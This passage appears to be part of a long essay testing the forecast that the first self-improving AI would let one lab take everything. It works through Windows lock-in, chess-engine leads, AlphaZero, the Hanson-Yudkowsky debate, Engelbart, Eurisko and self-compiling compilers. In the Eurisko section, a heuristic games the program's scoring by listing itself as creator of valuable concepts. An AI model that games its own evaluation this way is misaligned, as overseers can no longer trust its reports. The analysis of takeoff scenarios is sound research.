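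In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the finding that Windows had more than 95% of the worldwide market for operating systems on PCs with Intel-compatible processors. Its share was still above 80% with the Macintosh included. The trial judge had left the Macintosh out of the market because a Windows user who wanted to switch had to buy a new computer and new programs, learn a different system and convert old files.

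The court attributed the strength of Microsoft's position to an "applications barrier to entry", meaning that a system with many users attracts developers, whose programs attract more users. Windows had more than 70,000 programs, while OS/2 had about 2,500 at its peak. Although nobody needs 70,000 programs, as Microsoft argued, the largest system is still the safest choice because people don't know which programs they will want in three years, like to have several of each kind to choose from, and want to be sure that new versions of their favourites will keep coming.

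Microsoft also argued that the barrier only showed that people liked Windows. The judges replied that the barrier would protect a dominant system whatever its quality, and so could "stave off even superior new rivals". They added that Microsoft had never had to overcome such a barrier, since no existing system had as many users or programs when MS-DOS and the first Windows appeared as Windows later did. When Microsoft replaced its own product with Windows 95, it kept the built-in functions that older Windows programs relied on, so developers could adapt those programs cheaply, but no rival could freely include the same functions.

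The judges accepted that Microsoft might have won its position fairly, but upheld the finding that it had protected that position illegally. Much of the case concerned Netscape's web browser and the programming language Java, which both ran on several operating systems and offered developers some of the same functions as Windows. If developers had come to rely on them instead of Windows, their programs would have run on almost any operating system and the barrier would have eroded. The court did not expect that to happen soon, but it held that Microsoft could still break the law by suppressing an early threat.

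The court cancelled the order to split the company, partly because the trial judge had given secret interviews to reporters during the case. Microsoft later settled with the government and remained a single company. In *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (2013), Liebowitz and Margolis complained that lock-in theory had entered antitrust cases, most famously this one, without enough evidence. Their criticism applies more to the theory than to this ruling, because the court did not need to find that Windows was worse than its rivals.

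### How phones got around Windows

Microsoft told the court that handheld devices already competed with Windows. The court disagreed because the trial judge had found that most people would buy such a device only to supplement a PC. That was true in 2001, but Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and Google's Android followed in 2008.

In March 2017 Android accounted for 37.93% of internet use across all devices and Windows for 37.91%, according to StatCounter data reported in Fortune (2017). By December 2025 the figures were about 39% for Android, 30% for Windows and 16% for iOS, according to *Usage share of operating systems*. Windows still had 71% on desktops and laptops. Phone makers never had to persuade people to give up Windows, because people bought phones for things they couldn't easily do with a PC, such as finding their way around a strange town. The 70,000 Windows programs were no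 use for that, so the applications barrier didn't protect Microsoft in the phone market.

Microsoft then tried to sell its own phone system, and the barrier worked against it. Developers wrote for the iPhone and Android because those had the users, and people avoided Windows phones because they lacked popular apps. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off more than $7 billion on it the following year. Its money, engineers and large lead on the desktop didn't make up for its late start.

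Browsers eventually lowered the barrier on the desktop too. Many people now write documents, read email and do their accounts on web pages that work on any system, as Netscape had hoped in the 1990s. Windows is still the most common desktop system, but it controls much less of what people do with computers than it did in 2001.

### Windows and the five questions

Firms could hire engineers from one another to improve their operating systems. In 1988 Microsoft recruited Dave Cutler and several colleagues from Digital Equipment Corporation to build Windows NT, on which every current version of Windows is based. But a rival couldn't hire all the outside developers whose programs made Windows more useful, and those developers had no reason to switch to another system until users did.

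Each new user made Windows more attractive to the next, but didn't make it any easier to improve. Windows Vista reached consumers in January 2007, more than five years after Windows XP, although Microsoft by then had more users and more money than ever. The winner-take-all forecast, by contrast, requires improvements to get easier as the leader advances, as a leader with a self-improving AI would expect.

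Rivals copied each other and could match the technology fairly quickly. Apple's designers took ideas from Xerox's research laboratory, and Microsoft took ideas from Apple. So, as with search engines, several developers had systems near the best available even when Windows had over 90% of the market.

Users stayed with an operating system because of their programs, their files and the habits they had learned. They had much stronger reasons to stay than Google's users do, since trying another search engine is free and takes seconds.

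Microsoft's power over other software firms didn't let it prevent a lawsuit or keep Apple and Google out of phones. But the lawsuit was slow. The appeals judges noted that just over six years had passed since the first disputed conduct, and that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". If an AI leader pulled ahead within months, a court this slow would rule long after the outcome was settled.

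### Lock-in and self-improvement

Some of this could happen again with AI. Companies build tools around one laboratory's model, store their documents and past conversations with it, and train their staff to use it. If outside developers then write mainly for the most popular model, its maker could keep most customers even after a rival builds a better one. But AI could also make switching easier, since a system that programs well could convert a company's tools to work with a competitor's model, a job that used to take human programmers months.

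Allen (2017) compared AI with seven other technologies, including desktop operating systems, in *Why artificial intelligence is different from previous technology waves*. He thought AI was unusually open because developers could get the main tools free and researchers published their results early. He contrasted this with desktop systems, which a few firms controlled and a single programmer could do little to improve. He also thought AI had no dominant platforms yet. Part of his account soon became outdated, as the leading laboratories began to keep the details of their best models secret.

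The lock-in that protected Windows differs from the advantage people have in mind when they forecast that the first self-improving AI will take everything. Arthur's model has a point of no return, like Yudkowsky's pile of uranium, but the lead in the model grows only as long as buyers keep choosing the same product. A laboratory whose AI improved itself wouldn't depend on customers in this way, and a laboratory with a billion users could fall behind in research and still be the most popular.

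Windows' dominance on desktops didn't extend to phones, because its stock of desktop programs was worth little there. Rivals of the leader in self-improving AI might likewise look for a new field where the leader's advantage doesn't help. But if that advantage is an AI that is good at research in general, it would probably be useful in the new field too.

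## Chess programs

Volunteers have made chess programs play each other since the 1980s and turned the results into ratings, so anyone can check how large a leader's advantage was and how long rivals took to close it. Web search has no agreed unit of quality, so nobody can say how many months Bing is behind Google. Chess programs are also closer to self-improving AI than Windows is, because they are a form of AI and some of the strongest now learn from games they play against themselves.

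The ratings use a system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts what share of the points the stronger one will take. For a rating lead of D, the formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. A lead of 10 gives 51%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. A draw counts as half a win, so a program that scores 64% over 100 games may have won 64 and lost 36, or won 28 and drawn 72.

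Only the gaps between ratings mean anything, because the whole scale can shift when testers add new opponents. In a 2009 list from CCRL, a group of volunteer testers, the program Zappa Mexico II had a rating of 3041 for fast games (Banks, 2009, *CCRL 40/40 and Blitz Ratings updated (28th August 2009)*). The same version had a rating of 2963 in a 2013 list (Hair, 2013, *Merger of the Also-Rans and CCRL 40/4*), although it had not become any worse at chess.

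### Deep Blue and the commercial programs

IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and won the rematch by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It ran on specialised chips and could evaluate 200 million positions a second, according to Internet Chess Club (2025). IBM never sold it. The company turned down Kasparov's request for another match and retired the machine.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that six games are too few to prove that Deep Blue was a better player than Kasparov. It dates programs overtaking the best human players to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902 on an ordinary PC, compared with Kasparov's best of 2851. So home computers took about nine years to reach the level that Deep Blue had shown for a week. This is the longest lag in the chess record, but nobody was trying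 hard to build a second Deep Blue, and IBM had stopped improving the first.

Meanwhile, small firms were selling chess programs to the public, most of which were written by one or two programmers. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated these programs from 1984 to 2023. Between 1995 and 2002, the leader at the end of each year differed from the year before, though Fritz and Chess Tiger each regained the lead after losing it. Shredder then led for three years, until Rybka overtook it.

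### Rybka, Houdini and Stockfish

Vasik Rajlich, a programmer and chess master, released the first version of Rybka in December 2005. In August 2008, its third version was 150 rating points above the second-best program on four processors, according to *CCRL update (22nd August 2008)* (Banks, 2008). That lead corresponds to an expected score of 70% in games between the two.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps in the Swedish ratings from 1984 to 2018 and found only one notable jump, worth about four years of normal progress. Part of it came from faster computers, which the Swedish testers introduced at the same time. The average program on their list gained 120 points in the year of the jump.

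Rybka's lead had halved to 74 points by August 2009, and in mid-2010 a new program, Houdini, matched it. An undated list by Wyngaarden, in *New Rating List*, shows Houdini 1.03 ahead of Rybka 4 by 13 points, within the margin of error. Rivals therefore took about two years to match the largest jump on record. Rybka did not extend its lead in that time. Its rating on the Swedish list, where it stayed first until 2012, was 3238 at the end of 2008 and 3221 four years later.

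Houdini then led for about three years, though it did not improve steadily. When version 2.0 came out in 2011, its first rating on *CEGT*, another rating list, was 28 points below that of the version it replaced (Schüle, 2011). But by March 2013, Houdini 3 was 96 points ahead of its nearest rival and 105 ahead of Stockfish, a free, open-source program.

That year Stockfish's developers started a system called Fishtest. When someone proposes a change to the program, volunteers' computers play tens of thousands of games between the old and new versions. The developers accept the change only if the new version does significantly better. Stockfish gained 120 points in twelve months and reached the top of the main rating lists. It shared the lead with Houdini and a program called Komodo for a few years, and from 2018 it was usually first.

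| Leader | In front | A measured lead | Time until rivals caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 1997 | None, because it played too few games | About 9 years, on ordinary PCs |
| Rybka | 2006 to mid-2010 | 150 points (August 2008) | About 2 years |
| Houdini | Mid-2010 to 2013 | 96 points (March 2013) | About 1 year |
| AlphaZero | From December 2017 | About 100 points over Stockfish 8 | 1 to 1½ years |

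AlphaZero, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, never appeared on a public rating list, so its row is based on a match and on later progress by other programs.

### The standings in 2026

The best programs are now very close in strength. CCRL tests them at Fischer random chess, in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. Torch, a private program owned by the website Chess.com, led the list in CCRL (2025). Stockfish 18 led the list in CCRL (2026), computed in February, and Reckless, a free program, was first by September.

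In that September list (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*), only 25 points separate the first program from the sixth. In August 2009 the gap was 195 points in ordinary chess on four processors. In November 2026 Stockfish was still first on CCRL's main list for ordinary chess, with a rating of about 3650. Its developers report that the latest version, released in September, gained up to 44 points over the previous one in their own tests.

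Some of this closeness comes from the way the testers measure. In TalkChess' *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024), a CCRL tester explains that the top programs look so far ahead that they rarely outplay each other. Most of their games are draws, and draws compress the ratings. If two programs draw nine games out of ten and the better one wins all the rest, it scores 55%, which gives it a lead of only 35 rating points. It might be far better at chess than its rival and still have only this small lead.

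Other tests show a wider gap. In January 2026, Schröder (2026, *Diary STC rating list*) ran 3,000 very fast games between a new version of Stockfish and Reckless. Stockfish won 670, lost 256 and drew the rest, which gave it 56.9% of the points, or a lead of about 48 Elo points.

### Papers, open code and decompiling

Rivals caught up quickly partly because they could read each other's work. Researchers had been publishing the basic methods for searching possible moves since the 1950s, and some programmers published complete programs.

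Fruit was the most influential of these. Its author, the French programmer Fabien Letouzey, released the code of every version up to 2.1, and a later version finished second in the 2005 world championship for chess programs. The licence let anyone reuse the code if they published their own program's code too. A program called Toga openly reused it on those terms and was tenth on CCRL's four-processor list in 2009.

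Letouzey later accused Rajlich of secretly using Fruit. A panel of chess programmers investigated for the International Computer Games Association, which runs the championship, and concluded that Rybka contained work copied from Fruit and an older program, Crafty. Rajlich denied it. The association disqualified Rybka in June 2011, as Chessprogramming Wiki's *WCCC 2008* records. Rybka had scored 8 out of 9 in the 2008 championship, but the results table in Game AI Forum's *16th World Computer Chess Championship* now lists HIARCS, which scored 7, as champion.

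Rybka's own methods leaked as well. Rajlich kept the program's code private and sold customers only the instructions for the processor. In 2009 an anonymous group published a strong free program called Ippolit. Rajlich said they had made it by decompiling Rybka 3, which means turning those instructions back into something a programmer can understand. Houdini's author acknowledged taking ideas from Ippolit's successors. One of these, IvanHoe, was only 14 points behind Rybka 4 in Wyngaarden's list. If both accusations are right, a rival's code helped Rybka gain its lead, and it lost that lead when others decompiled it.

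Decompiling a program requires a copy of it. Rybka's customers had one, but customers of an AI that runs on its maker's servers do not.

### From AlphaZero to free software

Until 2017 the leading programs evaluated positions with rules that people had written, such as how many points to deduct for a trapped bishop. AlphaZero replaced these rules with a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess but no human games, and trained it for nine hours on several thousand of Google's own chips. It reached the level of Stockfish, one of the leading programs, after four hours.

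AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish 8, scoring 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. In a further 1,200 games from popular openings, it scored 61%, a lead of about 78 Elo points. The two programs ran on very different hardware, so nobody can say exactly how much of the advantage came from AlphaZero's method.

DeepMind described the method but did not release the program. Volunteers rebuilt it, using donated computers to play the millions of training games. The table shows how the method spread from DeepMind's paper into free software. The finals listed are from the Top Chess Engine Championship, an online tournament for chess programs.

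| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | DeepMind publishes AlphaZero's method and results |
| January 2018 | Volunteers start Leela Chess Zero, a free program that uses the same method |
| Early 2019 | Leela loses the final to Stockfish by 50.5 to 49.5 |
| Spring 2019 | Leela wins the next final by 53.5 to 46.5 |
| September 2020 | Stockfish 12 uses a neural network small enough to run fast on an ordinary processor |
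| July 2023 | Stockfish's developers remove the last hand-written rules for judging positions |
| September 2026 | Stockfish 19 learns from hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network |

Free software developers took about a year and a half to turn DeepMind's paper into a program that could beat the best program of the old kind. Stockfish's developers adapted the small network of 2020 from programs for shogi, the Japanese form of chess, rather than from DeepMind's paper. In their tests, Stockfish 12 won ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 11, and Stockfish has won every final of the championship since.

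Stockfish also improved quickly without a neural network. Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero and 50 points stronger than version 10. Version 10, released in November 2018, was therefore about 100 points stronger than the version that lost, equal to AlphaZero's margin in the 100-game match. Programs often gain more against their own older versions than against other opponents, so the true figure may be smaller. Even so, many people working on the old method closed much of the gap with AlphaZero in about a year.

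### A program that makes its own training data

AlphaZero is the closest thing in this history to a product that improves itself. Its network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. The program uses these estimates to search ahead along the promising lines, which usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. It plays that move, continues against itself until the game ends, and saves every position with the moves the search favored and the final result. Training then adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to what the search found. The next games use the improved network, so their searches start from better estimates.

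No person has to supply examples, and each version produces better training data for the next. If an AI system could do research in this way, the critic in the 2010 thread could point to a mechanism that Windows lacked.

But AlphaZero's gains shrank as it trained. In the first four hours it went from random moves to the level of the best existing program, gaining thousands of rating points. In the other five hours it gained only about 100 more. The loop stops improving the network once the network can already predict the search's results. A network of fixed size can also store only so much, and a larger one needs more computing power from the start.

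Chess itself limits how high ratings can rise. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so a program that already draws with everyone has little left to gain on the rating scale. The top rating on the Swedish list rose by only 13 points between 2020 and 2023, after rising about 54 points a year for decades. Leela broke the list's 3600 barrier in May 2023 with a rating of 3610, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), but that rating was based on only 297 games, and the top rating was back down to 3586 by the end of the year.

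AlphaZero also never worked on its own learning algorithm. DeepMind's researchers wrote the algorithm, chose the size of the network and decided when to stop training, and getting better at chess did not help the program do any of this. When the gains ran out, people had to find the next idea. A system that could do AI research could try to change its own algorithm, and it might get past the point where AlphaZero levelled off. But its progress would be harder to check. Chess has exact rules and a clear result after every game, so AlphaZero could measure its progress over millions of quick games, while finding out whether a new way of training an AI is better can take weeks and a great deal of computing power.

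In a 2021 conversation (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky), Yudkowsky guessed that a graph of chess strength would jump for Deep Blue, level off, and jump again for AlphaZero and its relatives. Christiano replied with the Swedish ratings, which show neither jump. But those ratings include neither Deep Blue nor AlphaZero, so they are better evidence about the programs people could buy or download than about the best in the world.

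Go programs did improve in a sudden jump. Christiano's best guess was that AlphaZero arrived about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and he attributed this to how little anyone had invested in Go programs before. He thought large jumps become rarer as a technology becomes important and more people work on it, but he accepted that if AI improving AI were like AlphaZero, "then it would happen extremely fast".

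### If improvement follows the logarithm

The highest Swedish rating for a chess program rose in nearly a straight line, from 1631 in 1984 to 3573 in 2020, while computing power grew exponentially. A January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) used this contrast to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good had written that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. The post raised the possibility that designing machines is like playing chess, so that exponential improvement in the designer brings only linear improvement in its designs.

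In that case the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. If I is intelligence, T is time and k is a constant, then

dI/dT = k log I

According to the post, I then grows roughly like T log T. To check this, suppose I = kT log T. Its growth rate is k(log T + 1), and its logarithm is log T + log k + log log T. When T is large, the log T term is much larger than the others, so both sides of the equation are close to k log T and the solution fits. This growth is barely faster than a straight line, since T log T grows by a factor of 2.2 between year 1,000 and year 2,000, where a straight line would grow by a factor of 2.

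Suppose a system with intelligence 2 improves by 1 unit a year, and each doubling of its intelligence raises that speed by 1 unit a year. It would take about 125 years to reach 1,024, where it would improve by 10 units a year. If speed were instead proportional to intelligence, with the same starting intelligence and speed, it would take about 12.5 years.

The two laws also have different consequences for who holds the technology. If a rival follows the logarithmic law one year behind the leader, it is at about 1,014 when the leader reaches 1,024, a difference nobody would notice. Under the proportional law, the rival is at about 621, and the leader stays 65% ahead for as long as the growth lasts.

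The argument depends heavily on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. Under the Elo formula, each additional 120 points between two players doubles the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's. At 54 points a year, the best program's ratio against a fixed opponent doubled about every 2.2 years. By that measure, exponential inputs produced exponential output. The post reasonably calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, but nobody knows the natural measure of skill at designing machines.

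The exponential inputs also came from outside the chess programs. Chip makers supplied the computing power and programmers supplied the algorithms. The chess record therefore shows how skill responds to more resources, but contains no case of skill producing more resources. The post presents diminishing returns in machine design as very plausible rather than settled, and its main objection is to Good's "unquestionably".

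### What Yudkowsky took from chess

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* had set out a similar argument in 2013 as one of three possibilities, which it called an "intelligence fizzle". An AI invests work w in improving itself and gains log w, then adds this gain to the original work and tries again. With logarithms to base 2, 1,000 units of work produce a gain of 9.97, 1,009.97 units produce 9.98, and further rounds barely increase the gain.

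This is more pessimistic than the Princeton version, in which the machine keeps working and so never stops improving. Even if returns are logarithmic, the forecast depends on whether the AI gets one round of investment or a steady supply.

Yudkowsky's second possibility is that AI joins a world economy too large for any one system to matter much, and growth speeds up gradually. He defended the third, an intelligence explosion. He argued that human evolution had not needed ten times as long for each new step in ability, and that people have never been able to put the gains from a discovery into larger or faster brains, as an AI could. By the same reasoning, the steady chess curve can't show what happens when a product uses its skill to improve itself, because chess programs could not do so. Yudkowsky considered their progress relevant evidence, but he wanted each side to write down a curve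 for the returns on reinvestment and say which past observations would rule it out.

In 1999 Kasparov played one game over the internet against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move, and he won. Yudkowsky, in *New report*, lists the match under the question of how well human groups combine their abilities. If they combine them badly, one system that thinks better than any person could outperform a whole profession, and having many rivals might not threaten a leader. A reader commented there that the crowd was weak because a new member of a team of 5,000 will mostly think about moves that others have already considered, whereas computers can divide up a search without repeating each other's work.

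Chess programming offers a better way to cooperate than voting on every move. Hundreds of volunteers built Stockfish, which overtook programs written by talented individuals. The volunteers didn't have to agree on which changes to keep, because Fishtest measured whether each one helped. AI laboratories that read each other's papers are more like these volunteers than like Kasparov's opponents, as long as they keep publishing.

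### What chess leadership was worth

Chess is the closest match so far to self-improving AI on the first of the five questions, which asks what does the improving. Since 2017 some of the best programs have produced their own training data. But people still write the learning algorithms. Rivals can find such people or read their code, and they don't need to be rich to get computing power. By November 2026 volunteers had given Fishtest more than 20,900 years of processor time.

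Each further gain took more computing power than the last, because each doubling added roughly the same number of rating points. Draws now hide part of any remaining progress. In most cases, rivals caught up in one to two years. The best rating rose by about 54 points a year during that period, so a 100-point lead equaled about two years of ordinary progress and lasted about that long or less.

Almost nothing kept users with the leading program. Most programs use a common standard for exchanging moves, so a player can replace one with another in minutes and keep the same board on the screen. The German firm ChessBase has replaced the program inside its product Fritz several times, once with Rybka, without changing the product's name. The best-selling series, Chessmaster, sold more than five million copies without being the strongest. In 2009 its single-processor version was rated 346 points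 below Rybka, so Rybka would have taken about 88% of the points in games between them.

Chess differs most from the winner-take-all claim on the last question, whether leadership gives power outside the market. IBM got publicity from Deep Blue, and Rajlich got sales and some titles that he later lost. Being the best at chess doesn't help a program earn money, break into computers or design a better processor, so no leader could use its strength to hold others back.

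The low stakes probably also explain part of why rivals caught up so quickly. Volunteers gave away their code because they enjoyed the work and had little to lose. DeepMind could publish AlphaZero's method because its goals did not depend on staying ahead at chess. A laboratory with an equally large advance in automated research would have a strong reason to keep its method secret, and its rivals might then take much longer than a year and a half to catch up.

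## Tools built to improve their own makers

Some older tools helped their makers build the next version, as self-improving AI does. Windows and Google mostly lack this feature. AlphaZero lacked it too, because it improved at chess by playing itself, which didn't help DeepMind's researchers design its successor.

Hanson cited these tools in November 2008 to cast doubt on the forecast that a self-improving AI would outpace the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects the debate, opens with his imaginary company, UberTool.

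### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

In Hanson's terms, one type of tool aids another if people use it to improve the other. For example, a lathe can cut parts for a better drill, and the drill can then help make a better lathe. When such a cycle is short and the help is large, the whole set of tools may improve very quickly. Hanson thought these bursts of improvement usually ended soon, and that no more than three in human history had a large, lasting effect on the growth of the world economy.

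UberTool plans to start such a burst and keep it private. It would sell a few minor patents but use its main improvements only to make its own toolmakers more productive. It would end the secrecy once its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The plan is the winner-take-all forecast with a team of people and their tools in place of an AI.

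Hanson thinks Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying to build tools that improve their own makers. His 1962 paper for the Stanford Research Institute proposed using computers to "augment" human intellect. Nielsen (2015) quotes his definition, which includes "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation". Engelbart wanted a complete way of working, in which people would train to use the computer at every step of a problem.

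Engelbart's team built a system called NLS, short for "oN-Line System". Its users could edit text on a screen, follow links between documents and point at things with a mouse. In 1968 he showed it, along with video conferencing, to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco.

The people building NLS were the first to benefit from it. A programmer who could find and rearrange text faster would finish the next version sooner, and that version would speed up work on the one after. Engelbart called this strategy bootstrapping, and his team used the system to write NLS's own programs and manuals.

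Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Several members went to Xerox's research laboratory. Apple later took ideas from that laboratory, so the mouse came into wide use. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that a demonstration of modern software, sent back in time, would have helped Engelbart much.

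Engelbart's project is some evidence against UberTool, but not a clean test. He showed his best work to the public, which UberTool would never do, and he ran out of money before anyone could see what another twenty years of bootstrapping would produce. Still, his skilled team had several years with tools that most offices didn't get until the 1980s or later. If the feedback loop had been strong, the team should have become much faster at building software, and Hanson saw no sign that it had.

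### People as the part that didn't improve

Yudkowsky's first reaction to the comparison was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" After reading part of the 1962 paper, he took it more seriously, but he thought the plan had a basic flaw. NLS could help people type and organise their ideas but couldn't improve the brains that produced them.

Engelbart's paper praised how much easier it was to cut and paste text than to use a typewriter. Yudkowsky supposed that Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of the effort of writing is spent on the typewriter. An expected gain of 20% would then be only 2%, because most of the work is thinking of good sentences and arguments. If inventing better software is also mostly thinking, a better editor speeds up the development of the next editor only slightly. Yudkowsky remarked that the result would have been different if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's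 IQ by a point.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky believed that modern computers made office workers only 10% more productive than they had been in the 1950s. Yudkowsky answered that the important factor is how much of the gain goes into making better tools, and that most office work contributes nothing to that. The distinction is fair, but neither had measurements of how much computers had helped the people who design computers.

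Yudkowsky also argued that a team gains little from better private tools when most of the progress it uses comes from outside. Suppose a team makes 1% of the technical progress it uses and gets the rest from other people's chips, programs and research. If its private tools make it 50% more productive, its total progress rises by only 0.5%, so it hardly pulls ahead even if it keeps the tools secret. He noted that engineers used computers to design better computers for decades, yet no group or country turned an early lead in computing into control of the world.

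An AI laboratory can also be judged by how much it depends on outside progress. A laboratory that buys its chips and reads its rivals' papers is somewhat like Engelbart. It becomes more like UberTool as it does more of the research itself. Yudkowsky expected races to become less stable as each competitor takes over more of its own supply chain.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what would put one competitor far ahead. Hanson's list included designs that depend on a few crucial choices and large differences in resources, while information leaks and shared standards would keep competitors closer together. Yudkowsky added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work, and thought it largely explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would build on their past successes any more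 than human teams with tools do.

### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built a program that could change its own methods. It grew out of AM, a program that explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "to explore a concept, look for examples of it". AM started with 115 concepts about sets and reached numbers, multiplication and primes.

Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that after AM's first 200 discoveries, the share of good ones fell from 62.5% to under 10%. AM started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat thought this happened because he had written its heuristics for sets, and they didn't suit the arithmetic it had reached. Adding new heuristics by hand helped a little, so he decided to have a program look for them.

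This was harder than he expected. As Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983), AM made new concepts by changing small pieces of code in LISP, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, so changing one mathematical definition often produced another meaningful one. The same kinds of change to a heuristic almost always produced a useless rule. Lenat therefore invented a language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots, such as its conditions, actions and estimated worth. Changing one slot usually produced a rule that made sense.

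Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as every other concept, so a heuristic for improving concepts could also improve heuristics, including the ones that did the improving. For example, Eurisko could derive "investigate cases close to extremes" from "investigate extreme cases".

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game, such as acceleration and armour, and ran the program at night. It simulated about 10,000 battles and revised its fleets after each one.

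Eurisko easily won the 1981 national tournament. Most entrants brought about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships with one enormous gun each. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, with heavy armour and many small weapons. In the first battle it lost 50 ships but destroyed 19 of its opponent's 20. The fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit, an idea that came from a simulated battle in which one lifeboat kept surviving.

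For 1982 the organisers changed the rules and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. Eurisko won again because some of the heuristics it had found were general enough to work under the new rules. The organisers then told Lenat that they would stop holding the tournament if he entered and won in 1983, and he withdrew. Eurisko's lead lasted at least two years and ended because the organisers controlled the game.

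Lenat did much of the work himself. Each morning he read the night's results, encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes that would have wasted much of Eurisko's time. He credited the win "60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and added that neither could have won alone.

Douglas Lenat also caught rules in Eurisko that only looked useful. During one run, he noticed that the program kept raising the worth score of a new heuristic. The heuristic just found the most valuable new concepts and listed itself as their creator. A program that judges its own improvements can fill up with rules like this if nobody checks the scoring.

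Lenat had hoped that Eurisko would rewrite its own control code, the part that decides what to work on next, but he reported that this "has always resulted in bugs". It did make parts of its LISP code more efficient. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, covers its work on microchips. Better chips could in principle have made Eurisko faster, but the link was weak. Johnson mentions a new memory cell that would have been easiest to build on a Möbius strip, a loop of material with a half twist.

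Eurisko's improvements eventually stopped, as AM's had. Lenat's later explanation was that programs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge. For each new subject, somebody had to enter many concepts and starting heuristics by hand. The wiki editors Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox say that this led him to start Cyc, a huge hand-written database of common sense. In 1993 he and a colleague, R. V. Guha, wrote that the bottleneck in AI was content rather than program design.

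Hanson found this plausible and thought it made a sudden takeoff less likely, since a clever redesign would matter less if most of the difficulty lay in acquiring knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He believed Eurisko lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most bad options. Both explanations fit the record, because Lenat supplied the knowledge and much of the insight.

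### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler translates source code, which people write, into instructions that a processor can run. An optimizing compiler looks for instructions that do the same job faster. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so they can translate their own source code.

This seems to allow endless improvement. Suppose a programmer writes the source code for a new compiler whose output runs twice as fast as the old compiler's. The old compiler takes ten minutes to translate that source code, and the new compiler's method of translating requires as much work as the old one's.

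| Build | Which compiler does the translating | Time | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The old compiler | 10 minutes | The new compiler, in slow instructions |
| 2 | The result of build 1 | 10 minutes | The new compiler, in fast instructions |
| 3 | The result of build 2 | 5 minutes | An exact copy of the result of build 2 |
| 4 | The result of build 3 | 5 minutes | The same copy again |

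Compiling an optimizing compiler with itself speeds it up only once. The compiler is allowed to change how fast a program runs but not what it does, so the recompiled version chooses the same instructions as before, only faster. Compiling it again therefore produces an identical program. GCC's developers use this to test the widely used free compiler, building it three times and checking that the second and third results match.

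Yudkowsky pointed out an exception. If a compiler searches for improvements until its time runs out, a faster version would find more of them. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, that speedup might lead to another 4%, then 0.8%, and so on. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, a multiplication factor of 0.2 in terms of his uranium pile, so the gains add up to only 25%.

To get past 25%, a programmer has to think of a better way to optimize. The faster compiler shortens the programmer's wait but doesn't help them come up with the idea.

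### The arithmetic of one slow step

In all three cases the tool sped up part of the work and a person still had to do the rest.

| Tool | What it sped up | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| NLS | Writing, editing and finding documents | Thought of new features and how to build them |
| Eurisko | Trying out designs and rules | Supplied the concepts and removed bad rules |
| Self-compiling compiler | Translating its own source code | Invented better optimizations |

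Computer engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law. If a tool makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

times faster. Suppose a job takes 100 days and a tool can help with 90 of them. If it makes that part ten times faster, the job takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, about a fifth of the original time. If it makes that part instant, the other 10 days remain, so the job is at most ten times faster.

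The same limit applies when the tool helps to build its own successor. Suppose the first new version takes 100 days, including 10 days of human thought, and each version halves the time needed for everything else. The next versions take 55 days, 32.5 days and about 21 days. The time per version approaches 10 days but never falls below it, so the team's speed levels off at about ten times what it was at the start.

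People can also spend a long time on a step that looks trivial. Yudkowsky cited the Windows Vista shutdown menu, which 43 people at Microsoft had input on. They argued for over a year and produced a couple of hundred lines of code, so a faster compiler would have saved almost none of that time.

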